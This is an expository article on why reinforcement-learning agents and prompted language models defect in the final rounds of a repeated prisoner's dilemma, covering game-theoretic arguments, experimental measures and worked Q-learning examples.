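# Endgame defection by learning agents in repeated games: learned disposition, response to a cue, or artefact of the environment

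## The repeated game, the learning agents and three explanations of late defection

Endgame defection occurs in a repeated game when two players cooperate for most of the game, and then one or both stop cooperating in the last round or the last few. Economists have observed people doing this in laboratory experiments for decades. Computer agents that learn from rewards do it too, and so do some language models that play from a written description of the rules.

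The usual setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the literature, 5 is the temptation payoff, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 point more if the partner defects, so in a single round it is the better choice either way. Yet the two players earn 2 points between them if both defect, compared with 6 if both cooperate.

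The same pair now plays ten rounds. Both cooperate for nine and collect 27 points each. In the tenth, one of them defects and finishes with 32 points against the partner's 27. The partner cannot retaliate because there is no eleventh round. Each would have scored 30 if both had cooperated to the end, and 10 if both had defected throughout. Backward induction, which solves the game from its last round back to its first, leads to defection in all ten rounds, so the cooperation in the first nine rounds needs explaining as much as the defection in the tenth.

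### What the players know about the end

The number of rounds in a game is its horizon, and what the players know about it matters a great deal. A horizon is known if the players are told the number in advance, hidden if the experimenter fixes the number but doesn't tell them, and random if each round may be the last with a stated probability. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) compared all three with eighty students playing in pairs. One group knew that the game would last 22 rounds. A second group played 28 but knew only that there would be at least 22. Two other groups also had at least 22, after which the game continued with a probability of 1/6 in one group and 5/6 in the other.

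Each arrangement has a drawback. A known horizon is transparent but encourages endgame effects. A hidden horizon may avoid them, but the experimenter has little idea how long the players expect the game to last. A random horizon gives everybody the same stated odds and lets theorists apply results about games without a fixed end. However, as Selten and others objected, participants know that no session can go on forever. In the experiment, cooperation fell significantly in the last three periods under the known horizon, with no comparable drop under the others. Average cooperation over the whole game did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only ten pairs in each, the test was weak.

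Experiments on language models use the same arrangements, though sometimes with less clear distinctions between them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, stated the total number of rounds in the prompt given to the model. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, used a hidden horizon of fifteen rounds, showing the current round number but not the total. The game in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also has a hidden horizon, of thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions a good chance of another round, so the horizon looks random to the model.

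Comparisons between known and random horizons can mislead if the games also differ in expected length. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares a game with a known horizon of 50 rounds to one with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each turn, which lasts 20 rounds on average. This difference matters because people cooperate more in games they expect to be longer, as Normann and Wallace found in a later version of their study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation* (2011). *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids the problem by matching the expected number of rounds.

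### Two measures and their faults

The final-round drop is the cooperation rate in the last round minus the rate in the round before, so it is negative when cooperation falls. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time through round nine and never in round ten, a fall of more than 54 percentage points.

The cooperation rate in the last round alone is a poorer guide to endgame defection. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100 per cent and ended at 57 per cent, but this drop may be a response to its opponents' defections rather than a milder case of endgame defection. The frontier models in Affonso's study played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves and after fewer than 5 per cent of their defections. A player like that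 stops cooperating with a defector in round two or eight just as it does in round ten. Comparing adjacent rounds removes most of this effect, and looking only at games in which both sides had cooperated until then removes more.

The other common measure is the round of first defection, which shows how far defection has spread from the end of the game towards the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this measure mixes a player's plan with mistakes in carrying it out. Suppose a player means to cooperate for four rounds and defect from the fifth on, but in early games follows this plan only six times in ten and otherwise defects sooner by mistake. As the mistakes disappear with practice, the average round of first defection moves later, although the plan has not become more cooperative. In one of the paper's treatments,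 the first defection did come later with practice, at least for a while, as the last cooperative move came earlier. Reporting both rounds makes the problem visible. Learning agents need the same care, because many of them choose at random now and then during training, and a random defection in round three still counts as a first defection.

### How a learning agent meets the game

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. In every round the agent receives an observation, which is whatever information about the game the designer passes to it. Its policy turns that observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. It then receives a reward, here the points for the round. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

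return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, 3 points in the next round count as 2.7 now. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there on, given how both players currently play. The future affects the agent's choice only through this value. Giving up 2 points now raises the agent's expected return only if cooperation leads to a situation of sufficiently higher value, and after the last round the value is zero.

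A random ending can have the same effect as a discount factor. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, ended each training game with a probability of 0.1 at every step, so games lasted ten rounds on average. This is equivalent to an endless game with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

An agent's policy can depend only on what the agent observes. In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), the game lasts six rounds and the agent observes only the previous pair of moves. There are five possible observations (the start and four combinations of moves), so the policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating. The agent cannot single out the sixth round for defection, because mutual cooperation in round five produces the same observation as mutual cooperation in round two. Baker's agents also observe the current step number, so they could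 in principle treat round ten differently from round nine.

The opponent matters just as much. It may be a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, or, in self-play, a copy of the agent that changes whenever the agent does. Baker, summing up earlier work, reports that an agent trained against tit-for-tat in a game of fixed length learns to cooperate until the last step, while agents that learn against each other often end in mutual defection. Agents that defect from the first round show no endgame defection, since they have no earlier cooperation to break off.

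### Game-trained agents and prompted language models

The agents just described are game-trained, meaning that the rewards of the repeated game shaped their parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. The developer of a prompted language model instead trains it on a large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. The experimenter only describes the game to the model and asks for a move.

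Late defection can therefore have different origins in game-trained agents and language models. A game-trained agent has to reach the last round many times and collect the extra points for defecting there. A language model may have learned the argument for defecting from a textbook in its training data. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes a Mixtral model's reasoning for defecting in the third and last round of a game, which was that "there are no future rounds to consider for reciprocity". This is the standard argument, worded almost as it usually is. It is harder to establish that the argument produced the choice, since a model's written reasons need not be the causes of its action.

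Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, connected the two cases by training language models on the game itself. They removed the name of the game from the prompt, relabelled the actions A and B, and trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent maximising its own points. The models started with cooperative tendencies, but by the end of training their average rewards had fallen to the level of mutual defection. How a language model plays when prompted therefore poorly predicts how the same model plays after training on the game. Likewise, a small network that has learned from points alone to defect at step ten offers no evidence about how a language model responds to the words "round 10 of 10".

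Anyone with a modest computer can retrain a small network from scratch with one factor changed, but nobody outside Google can do that with Gemini. Evidence about commercial models therefore comes mainly from altering the prompt or comparing finished models.

### Disposition, cue, artefact

Three explanations of late defection are in play, and each amounts to a claim about what would happen if somebody changed one thing.

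According to the disposition explanation, training has stored a tendency in the agent's parameters that shows across many inputs. If so, changing the training while keeping the game and the prompt the same should change the behaviour. Affonso's results seem to fit this. With the same rules, stated length and prompt, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation dropped to zero in that round, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano defected almost always from the first round. The difference must therefore lie in the models. But the models differ in size, data and training method, and Affonso concedes that observational data cannot identify the cause. The study also planned to vary the framing of the game but did not do so at scale, so it is unclear whether the tendencies would persist if the game were described differently.

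The cue explanation says that something in the present input, most obviously a statement of which round is last, triggers the defection. If so, removing or altering that cue while keeping the agent's parameters fixed should change the action. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* makes this kind of alteration when it gives models either a fixed number of rounds or a probability of continuing. The alteration should change only the horizon, because other parts of the prompt might also affect the results. For this reason, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets up a ten-round dilemma with fixed payoffs and varies the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format of the game's history. If a rewritten prompt drops the horizon and also changes the framing, its effect can't be attributed to either change alone. Even an effect due only to the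 horizon would not identify the motive. Embrey and colleagues point out that people may defect in a last round because they have no future with this partner or because they expect the partner to defect, and the same cue would trigger defection for either reason.

On the artefact explanation, late defection comes from how the environment was built or the moves were scored, and it disappears once the design is corrected. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found an example in their own data. They had capped the length of each answer, and Kimi K2, a model that reasons at length before it replies, often reached the cap and returned nothing. The software recorded every empty answer as a defection, and these made up 1,498 of the model's 1,920 recorded moves. Cooperation across all models declined to 76 per cent in the raw records, but it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round fifteen when empty answers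 are excluded.

There the defections never took place, but real defections can also be an artefact of the environment. *AI4GCC* (2023), a paper on the difficulties of multi-agent reinforcement learning, notes that games of fixed length are convenient for the experimenter but make cooperation hard to sustain in theory, and suggests drawing the length at random instead. An agent that defects at the end of a fixed-length game is playing it well. The defection is an artefact because the designer wanted to model a relationship with no set end but fixed the length for convenience.

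These explanations can all be true of the same agent. Suppose that a designer trains one on games of exactly ten rounds and includes the step number in the observation. The agent learns to defect at step ten. Its parameters now hold the tendency, the number ten triggers it, and the fixed length taught it. Baker's procedure shows how to pull some of this apart: the training games ended at random, while the test games lasted exactly ten rounds. During training, step ten was no more likely to be the last than step four, so a sudden fall in cooperation at step ten of the test could not come from a lesson that games end there. (Baker reports the total number of defections in a game, so his published counts do not reveal whether such a fall occurred.)

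The behaviour also cannot be divided into a share due to training and a share due to the prompt. Imagine a model whose cooperation falls by 60 percentage points in round ten. Deleting the number of rounds from its prompt shrinks the fall to 10 points. Retraining it on games of random length, with the number left in the prompt, also shrinks the fall to 10. Each change removes 50 points, and adding the two effects gives 100, more than the original 60, because the behaviour depended on the training and the wording at once. For such a model, the choice between disposition and cue has no answer. An experiment can still measure how much the fall shrinks under each change alone and under both together.

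## Why theory predicts defection from the first round, and when late defection is the better reply

Two players should never cooperate if both want as many points as possible, both know that the game ends after ten rounds, and each knows these things about the other. The argument for this, called backward induction, starts in round ten. No rounds follow it, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so both players defect. In round nine, both can foresee that they will defect in round ten whatever they do now. Only the points of round nine are therefore at stake, and defecting earns more of those too. The same reasoning then applies to round eight and each earlier round, back to round one.

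A shorter proof does not rely on the players' reasoning. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply to the other's. Suppose that some equilibrium included cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player cooperates. That player could instead defect in this round and all later ones. The change earns at least 1 extra point immediately. The player loses nothing later, because mutual defection would have given 1 point a round, and a player who defects always gets at least that. The original plan was therefore not a best reply, so the pair of plans was not an equilibrium.

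This proof covers only the moves actually played. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a plan that defects unless the partner cooperated in, say, the fifteenth round. Against a partner who never cooperates, this plan does as well as any other because the exception never applies. Game theorists exclude such plans by requiring each plan to be a best reply from every possible point in the game onwards, a condition called subgame perfection. The only plan that meets this condition is to defect in every round, whatever has happened before.

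Backward induction requires players to hold more beliefs about each other the further back it goes. To defect in round ten, a player only has to want points. To defect in round nine, she must also expect her partner to defect in round ten whatever she does. To defect in round eight, she must expect him to defect in round nine, which he will do only if he expects her to defect in round ten. By round one, the chain is nine beliefs long. Theorists usually assume the whole chain at once by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that each player knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit.

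### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat

If the partner is a fixed program playing tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout still earns 30 points and defecting only in round ten still earns 32. A player who defects in rounds nine and ten gets 24 points from the first eight rounds, 5 in round nine and 1 in round ten, when tit-for-tat retaliates, for a total of 30. Each additional earlier round of defection lowers the total by another 2 points, down to 14 for a player who always defects. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to defect only in round ten.

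The result changes if the partner plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects in round ten whatever has happened. Waiting until round ten to defect now earns 28, while defecting from round nine still earns 30. The table shows these totals and also those against a partner who defects in both of the last two rounds whatever has happened.

| Player defects from | Partner plays tit-for-tat throughout | Partner defects regardless in round 10 | Partner defects regardless in rounds 9 and 10 |
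|---|---|---|---|
| never | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| round 10 | **32** | 28 | 25 |
| round 9 | 30 | **30** | 26 |
| round 8 | 28 | 28 | **28** |
| round 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

In each column, the best reply is to start defecting one round before the partner would. A player gains nothing by starting earlier than that. Against a partner who defects only in round ten, starting in round eight earns no more than waiting until the last round. Unravelling therefore has to proceed one round at a time, and each step benefits a player only once the partner has taken the previous step or the player expects the partner to take it.

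Waiting until round ten to defect can be the better reply even if the player isn't certain that the partner plays tit-for-tat. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, except that with probability x it defects in round ten regardless. Waiting until round ten earns 28x + 32(1 − x) = 32 − 4x on average, and defecting from round nine earns 30 either way. Defecting a round earlier is therefore better only if x is greater than 1/2. If a third of all partners defect in the last round regardless and the rest play tit-for-tat, nobody has a reason to defect in round nine, and defection can stay in round ten.

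The same behaviour can therefore be the best reply to one partner and a mistake against another. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth is playing the best reply, so there is no need to explain why it doesn't defect sooner. Two copies of that agent playing each other earn 28 points each, but either could earn 30 by defecting from round nine, so if both keep waiting until round ten, something is preventing them from switching to the better reply.

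### When the end is random

Suppose instead that the game continues after each round with probability p. Both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever, a plan known as a grim trigger. A player who goes on cooperating can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p)

points. One who defects now gets 5 points, followed by 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both totals by 1 − p shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, that is, if p is at least 1/2. For other payoffs the threshold is the temptation minus the reward, divided by the temptation minus the punishment.

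No harsher threat is available, since a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, so no plan can sustain permanent mutual cooperation when p is below 1/2. Milder punishments need a higher p to sustain cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, score 0 in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. This earns 5 points over the two rounds instead of an expected 3 + 3p, so defecting once is better when p is below 2/3.

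A game with p = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, as long as the game with a known horizon, but rational players with common knowledge can cooperate only in the random game. They don't have to, because permanent defection by both remains an equilibrium at any value of p. Cooperation also requires a high enough probability that the game will continue. In one version of the Normann and Wallace experiment, the game continued after round 22 with a probability of only 1/6. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection would be the only rational choice from round 22 on, and backward induction would extend it to every earlier round, as though the end were known.

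A related objection is that every real relationship has an upper limit on its length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who cannot complete more than 10¹² sales in a thousand years. If both know the limit, they would defect on reaching it, so they would also defect in the round before, and so on back to today. But if p, the probability of another round, never falls to zero, the game has no upper limit, and longer games are only increasingly improbable. If p does fall to zero at some point, players who know all the probabilities know which round is the last. Neither model fits the shopkeeper and the customer well, because they know that there is a limit but not where it lies.

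*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even when the number of rounds is fixed, a very small departure from common knowledge of that number makes cooperation possible in equilibrium. This matters for games that hide the number of rounds from the players.

### Doubt about the partner

Game theorists disagree about whether common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. Aumann, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), proved that it does in games of perfect information, where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. His proof requires players to be rational at every decision point, including those that rational play never reaches. Critics such as Binmore objected to this counterfactual requirement. If a partner who should have defected in round one has cooperated for eight rounds,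 it is unclear why anybody should still count on his rationality in round nine. Reny, in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), showed that in the game he analysed, rationality cannot remain a common belief throughout every possible course of play. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, weakened the requirement so that players must know that the others will be rational at later decision points, but not that they were at earlier ones. An earlier lapse then does no harm, provided that players remain confident about each other's future rationality. Aumann's theorem doesn't cover the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players move simultaneously, but unexpected cooperation raises the same difficulty there.

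Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, avoided the dispute by building the doubt into the game from the start. Their players, Row and Column, know when the game ends, but Column thinks there is a small probability δ that Row can only play tit-for-tat.

Suppose sixty rounds remain and δ, the probability that Row plays tit-for-tat, is 0.1. Column could cooperate until Row first defects, and then defect for good. If Row plays tit-for-tat, this earns her 180 points, 120 more than mutual defection would. If he doesn't, she ends up at worst 1 point below the mutual defection total, because he can exploit her only once. Her expected gain is therefore 0.1 × 120 = 12 points, and her expected loss is at most 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points.

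A rational Row can work this out too, so he has reason to imitate tit-for-tat. His first unprovoked defection would earn him 2 extra points, but it would also prove that he is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction would then apply, and both players would defect for the rest of the game. With many rounds left, he would lose more than he gained. Both kinds of Row therefore behave identically in the early rounds, and Column learns nothing about which kind she faces. Towards the end, Row has less to lose by revealing that he is rational, and cooperation breaks down. Kreps and colleagues describe this last phase as very complex and don't solve it in full.

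What they do prove is that the number of rounds with any defection has a ceiling that depends on δ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If one also sets aside every equilibrium that both players could improve on by moving to another, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ

rounds remain. Here a is the temptation payoff and b the sucker's payoff, rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a = 2 and b = −1/2, and the formula becomes 3 + 6/δ. If δ is 0.1, nobody defects while more than 63 rounds remain, so a game of 1,000 rounds begins with at least 937 rounds of unbroken cooperation.

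For a ten-round game, the same formula guarantees nothing unless δ is above 6/7. Kreps and colleagues concede that the limit is loose. In one of their examples, Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, so defection should occur only in the last round, but the formula allows it in all of the last ten. Most experiments on learning agents and language models use short games, for which the theorem provides a mechanism but no usable prediction of when defection should begin. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on human players in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of how those players behaved.

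Cooperation can last until near the end even if Column knows that Row is rational, provided he isn't sure that she knows. He will keep playing tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she will act as if deceived because she benefits too. The same is true if Row knows that Column knows, but she isn't sure that he does, and Kreps and colleagues observe that one could continue adding levels indefinitely. So two players may both be rational, and both know it, and still cooperate for most of the game, as long as their rationality isn't common knowledge.

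However, whether doubt about a partner can sustain cooperation depends on what the player suspects. In a second model, a player suspects that the partner enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player has this suspicion, both defect throughout. If both have it, an equilibrium with long cooperation exists, but so do others without it. A partner who likes mutual cooperation will still defect if he expects defection, whereas a tit-for-tat player opens with cooperation whatever he expects. Knowing that a partner might be committed to reciprocating is therefore more useful than knowing that he likes mutual cooperation.

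### Players who settle for nearly the best

Indifference to small gains, like doubt, can stop unravelling. The economist Roy Radner formalised this idea as an epsilon-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing plans alone. He applied it to firms in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009), a reprint of a 1980 paper.

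In the ten-round game, a player who cooperates to the end with a conditional cooperator scores 30, but would score 32 by defecting in the last round. If the partner defects in round ten, defecting one round earlier than the partner raises the player's score from 28 to 30. If the partner defects in the last two rounds, it raises the score from 26 to 28. Each step of this unravelling gains 2 points however long the game is, which averages 0.2 points a round over ten rounds and 0.002 over a thousand. Players who overlook an average gain that small can cooperate almost to the end of a long game, or right to the end.

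A gain of 2 points looks negligible before the game, next to a total of 3,000, but in the last round it is the difference between 3 points and 5. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, proposed a stricter definition that measures the gain at the moment of deviation. Cooperation in the last round meets this definition only if epsilon is at least 2. Radner's approach also explains long cooperation better than its collapse, because players who don't care about 2 points have no strong reason to defect in round ten either. Late defection is easier to explain if players ignore the gain when it is spread over the whole game but notice it when they can take it immediately.

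A limited ability to count rounds can have a similar effect. A player has to keep track of the round to defect in the last one, and a simple enough machine, like the agents in *Best Response Shaping*, can't count that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that frequent cooperation can be an equilibrium among machines with such limits.

As the same entry notes, each of these accounts also allows equilibria with very little cooperation, and Fudenberg and Maskin showed that they can support any level of cooperation. The theory is therefore compatible with an agent that cooperates until round nine and with one that stops cooperating in round three.

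### Unravelling without reasoning

So far the players have compared plans and formed beliefs about each other. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens if they do neither. In their model of an infinite population, each player follows a fixed strategy. Strategies that score above the average spread at the expense of the rest, and a low rate of mutation keeps reintroducing all the others. (Binmore's terms for the two routes to an equilibrium are "eductive", by reasoning, and "evolutive", by selection. Training by reward is closer to the second.)

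The first version has eleven strategies, each of which cooperates conditionally for a set number of rounds, from zero to ten, and then defects. At the start, every player is willing to cooperate for all ten rounds. The strategy that defects only in round ten then takes over because it earns extra points at the end, while permanent defectors would still do badly. Once that strategy is common, defecting from round nine earns more, and the population shifts step by step to earlier defection until permanent defectors dominate. Selection follows the same steps as backward induction, although none of the players reason. If mutations are frequent, cooperation returns from time to time, but at a mutation rate of about 1 in 4,000 it doesn't. Lindgren and Verendel prove that a population of defectors is stable if mutation is rare enough.

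They then added two kinds of strategy that respond differently to the first round. Convincers cooperate in the first two rounds even if the partner defected in round one. Followers defect in round one but switch to cooperating if the partner cooperated. Both then act as ordinary conditional cooperators up to some later round. Backward induction still rules out cooperation in this larger set, so a theorist looking only for equilibria would expect no change.

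However, a population of permanent defectors can return to cooperation. Followers in such a population are never invited to cooperate, so they score as well as the rest and their numbers can drift upwards. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, consider a Convincer and a Follower who are both willing to cooperate through round nine. The Convincer earns 25 points, whereas a permanent defector would earn 10 against the same Follower. Against a permanent defector, the Convincer earns 8, which is 2 fewer than it would earn by defecting. Convincers therefore outscore permanent defectors once Followers make up more than 2/17 of the population, or about 12 per cent. Cooperation then spreads, unravels again from the last round, and the cycle repeats.

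The cycle is driven by the response to a move that should never occur in equilibrium, and Aumann's critics insisted on the importance of such responses. Lindgren and Verendel found recurring cooperation only in the part of the payoff range where temptation and punishment payoffs are low, though this part grows with the length of the game. As mutation becomes rarer, the population spends a smaller share of each cycle cooperating. For some payoffs, the population can either settle into stable defection or cycle repeatedly, depending on where it starts.

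A model can also prevent unravelling by accident if it leaves out some strategies. Lindgren and Verendel give the example of a model with only three strategies, which cooperate for zero, five or ten rounds. Each is an equilibrium. Against a ten-round cooperator, a player gets 30 points by cooperating throughout and only 24 by defecting from round six. The player cannot defect in round ten alone, which would start the unravelling. Lindgren and Verendel call the additional equilibria an artefact of the selection of strategies. Experimenters who let agents choose from only a few strategies can produce stable cooperation in the same way.

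## How reinforcement learning produces defection at the end, step by step

Q-learning is one of the simplest algorithms by which an agent can learn the ten-round game from points alone. The agent keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each action in each state. A state is whatever the agent observes before it moves. The Q-value estimates how many points the agent will collect from there to the end of the game if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After every round, the agent corrects one entry:

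Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the points just earned and s′ the next state. The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap between the target and the old estimate the agent closes. The target includes the agent's own current estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping carries information about the end of the game back to earlier rounds, one round at a time. If the programmer has coded round ten as a true end, no state follows it, so the target for that round is r alone.

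Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, list the conditions under which Q-values are certain to converge to the correct values. The environment must respond to the agent by fixed rules, the agent must store its values in a table and keep trying every action in every state, and the learning rate must fall suitably. A game against tit-for-tat can meet all these conditions. The guarantee no longer applies if the opponent is also learning, because its responses then don't follow fixed rules, or if the agent uses a neural network instead of a table.

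### Ten rounds against tit-for-tat, learned from points

Suppose the state contains the round number and the previous pair of moves, and γ is 1 so that values can be read as scores. Tit-for-tat cooperates if the agent cooperated in the previous round, so an agent that cooperated in round nine earns 5 points in round ten by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

In round nine, cooperating earns 3 points and leads to a round-ten state worth 5, for a total of 8. Defecting earns 5, but tit-for-tat then defects in round ten, where the agent can get at most 1 point, for a total of 6. In round eight, cooperating is worth 3 + 8 = 11. If the agent defects in round eight, it does best to cooperate in round nine for 0 points and defect again in round ten for 5, so defecting is worth 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. The earlier rounds follow the same pattern.

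| Round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | defect |
| 9 | 8 | 6 | cooperate |
| 8 | 11 | 10 | cooperate |
| 7 | 14 | 13 | cooperate |
| 1 | 32 | 31 | cooperate |

Late defection is therefore limited to one round. More training only makes the estimates more accurate, and accurate estimates for round nine are 2 points higher for cooperation than for defection.

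A discount factor below 1 can add defections unrelated to the end of the game. By the same calculation, the best plan with γ = 0.6 is to defect in rounds one, three, five and seven, cooperate in between so that tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, and defect again in round ten. If a study recorded only the round of first defection, endgame defection would seem to have spread back to the start, even though the early defections come from the agent's heavy discounting of future rewards.

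The agent may need many games to reach the values in the table. Suppose all entries start at 0, α is 0.1, and the agent explores by choosing at random in a tenth of all rounds. If it happens to cooperate the first time it reaches round ten, the entry for cooperating rises above 0 while the entry for defecting stays at 0. The agent then keeps cooperating in round ten, and its estimate for cooperating climbs towards 3. It can learn that defecting is better only from the rounds in which it defects at random. Each of these closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its estimate for defecting and 5, and the ninth raises that estimate to 3.06, above the estimate for cooperating. Half of the random choices are defections, so the agent defects in round ten in about one game in twenty, and nine trials take about 180 games. An agent that has trained for less than that may cooperate to the end because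 it has seldom tried defecting there.

### What the round number is worth

Without the round number, the agent sees only the previous pair of moves and can't tell when it is in round ten. Against tit-for-tat, an isolated defection gains 2 points but loses 3 in the next round, when the agent cooperates and tit-for-tat retaliates. Only a defection in round ten avoids this loss, so the agent's best policy is to cooperate throughout, for 30 points. Some other policies do defect in round ten by coincidence. For example, an agent that defects in the first round and whenever both players have just cooperated, and cooperates otherwise, will defect in rounds one, four, seven and ten and score 29.

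With the round number, the agent scores 32, which is 2 points more than it scores without it. When both agents are learners, however, the same information can harm them. Two agents that play tit-for-tat without seeing the round number score 30 each, and neither can score higher by changing its strategy. Once both can see the round number, each can gain by defecting in round ten, and unravelling can begin.

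### A partner that also learns

The usual justification for applying Q-learning to a game is that the other player can be treated as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct only if the other player's policy is fixed. While both players learn, each player's correct Q-values change with the other's policy.

Suppose the partner has already learned to defect in round ten. The agent then earns 1 point in that round for defecting and 0 for cooperating, whatever happened earlier. The partner still cooperates in round nine, so defecting there is worth 5 + 1 = 6 points and cooperating is worth 3 + 1 = 4. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in round nine is also worth 6, but cooperating is worth 8 because the agent can then exploit the partner in round ten. Once both agents defect in round nine as well, defecting in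 round eight is worth 7 and cooperating is worth 5, and defecting one round earlier gains 2 points again at each further step.

If two such agents' tables become correct and stop changing, the agents must defect in every round except when they explore at random. This follows from backward induction again, this time applied to the tables. Two learners that cooperate for eight rounds and then defect are therefore either still moving toward full defection or kept from it by something other than the points.

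One cause of delay is that the agent's estimates lag behind changes in its partner's behaviour. When the partner first starts to defect in round ten, the agent still values round ten at 5 points and cooperation in round nine at 8. If its table already holds the accurate value of 6 for defecting in round nine, the agent needs about 17 games at a learning rate of α = 0.1, or about 170 at α = 0.01, before its estimate for cooperating falls below 6. This lag postpones the collapse but would not prevent it over tens of thousands of games.

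The spread of defection to earlier rounds can also reverse. Defecting in round nine is the better choice only if the partner defects in round ten more than half the time. While the partner's estimates for round ten are still changing, its defection rate may move back and forth across one half, and the better choice in round nine changes each time.

Random exploration can slow the learning of endgame defection, but very heavy exploration leads directly to defection in every round. If both agents choose at random in a tenth of all rounds, each intended cooperation turns into a defection 5 per cent of the time, and only 44 per cent of games get through the first eight rounds without such an accident. Where accidents lead to retaliation, the agents are seldom still cooperating when they reach round nine, so they learn slowly what defecting there would earn. With very heavy exploration, a partner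 early in training moves mostly at random and cooperates or defects regardless of what the agent did before. Defecting is then better in every round, so both agents can learn to defect throughout without any unravelling.

A neural network computes the values from the state instead of storing them separately, so a correction for round ten also shifts the values for round nine. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that must treat both rounds alike scores 30 whether it cooperates in both or defects in both, because defection gains 2 points in round ten and loses 2 in round nine. The shared correction could therefore remove a defection in round ten or extend it to round nine. Between two learners, it could even speed up unravelling, if what an agent learns about round ten leads it to defect in round nine before its partner has given it any reason to.

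### Experiments with pairs of Q-learners

The contrast between fixed and learning partners appeared in early experiments. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained Q-learners against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. The agents differed in how many past moves they observed, how long they explored, and whether they stored values in a table or used a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Whether optimal play includes defecting at the end depends on the horizon.

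Every type of agent had difficulty against another learner. Sandholm and Crites attribute this to the partner's constant adaptation and its lack of a built-in policy that encourages cooperation, such as tit-for-tat. The agents that used more past moves, tables and longer exploration did best. The advantage of tables over recurrent networks fits the arithmetic above, since a table lets an agent correct what it has learned about one situation without disturbing the rest, but tables may also have done better because the two types differ in how easily they train.

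Later work has mostly studied games without a last round, and it helps explain how learners come to cooperate. Waltman and Kaymak proved that agents with no memory of past moves, which cannot retaliate, can settle on cooperation if the learning rate is 1 and exploration is very rare. Earlier experiments had found that such agents always learn to defect. At a learning rate of 1, an action's Q-value is the last payoff it earned. Mutual cooperation breaks down when one agent tries defection, but mutual defection ends only when both try cooperation in the same round.

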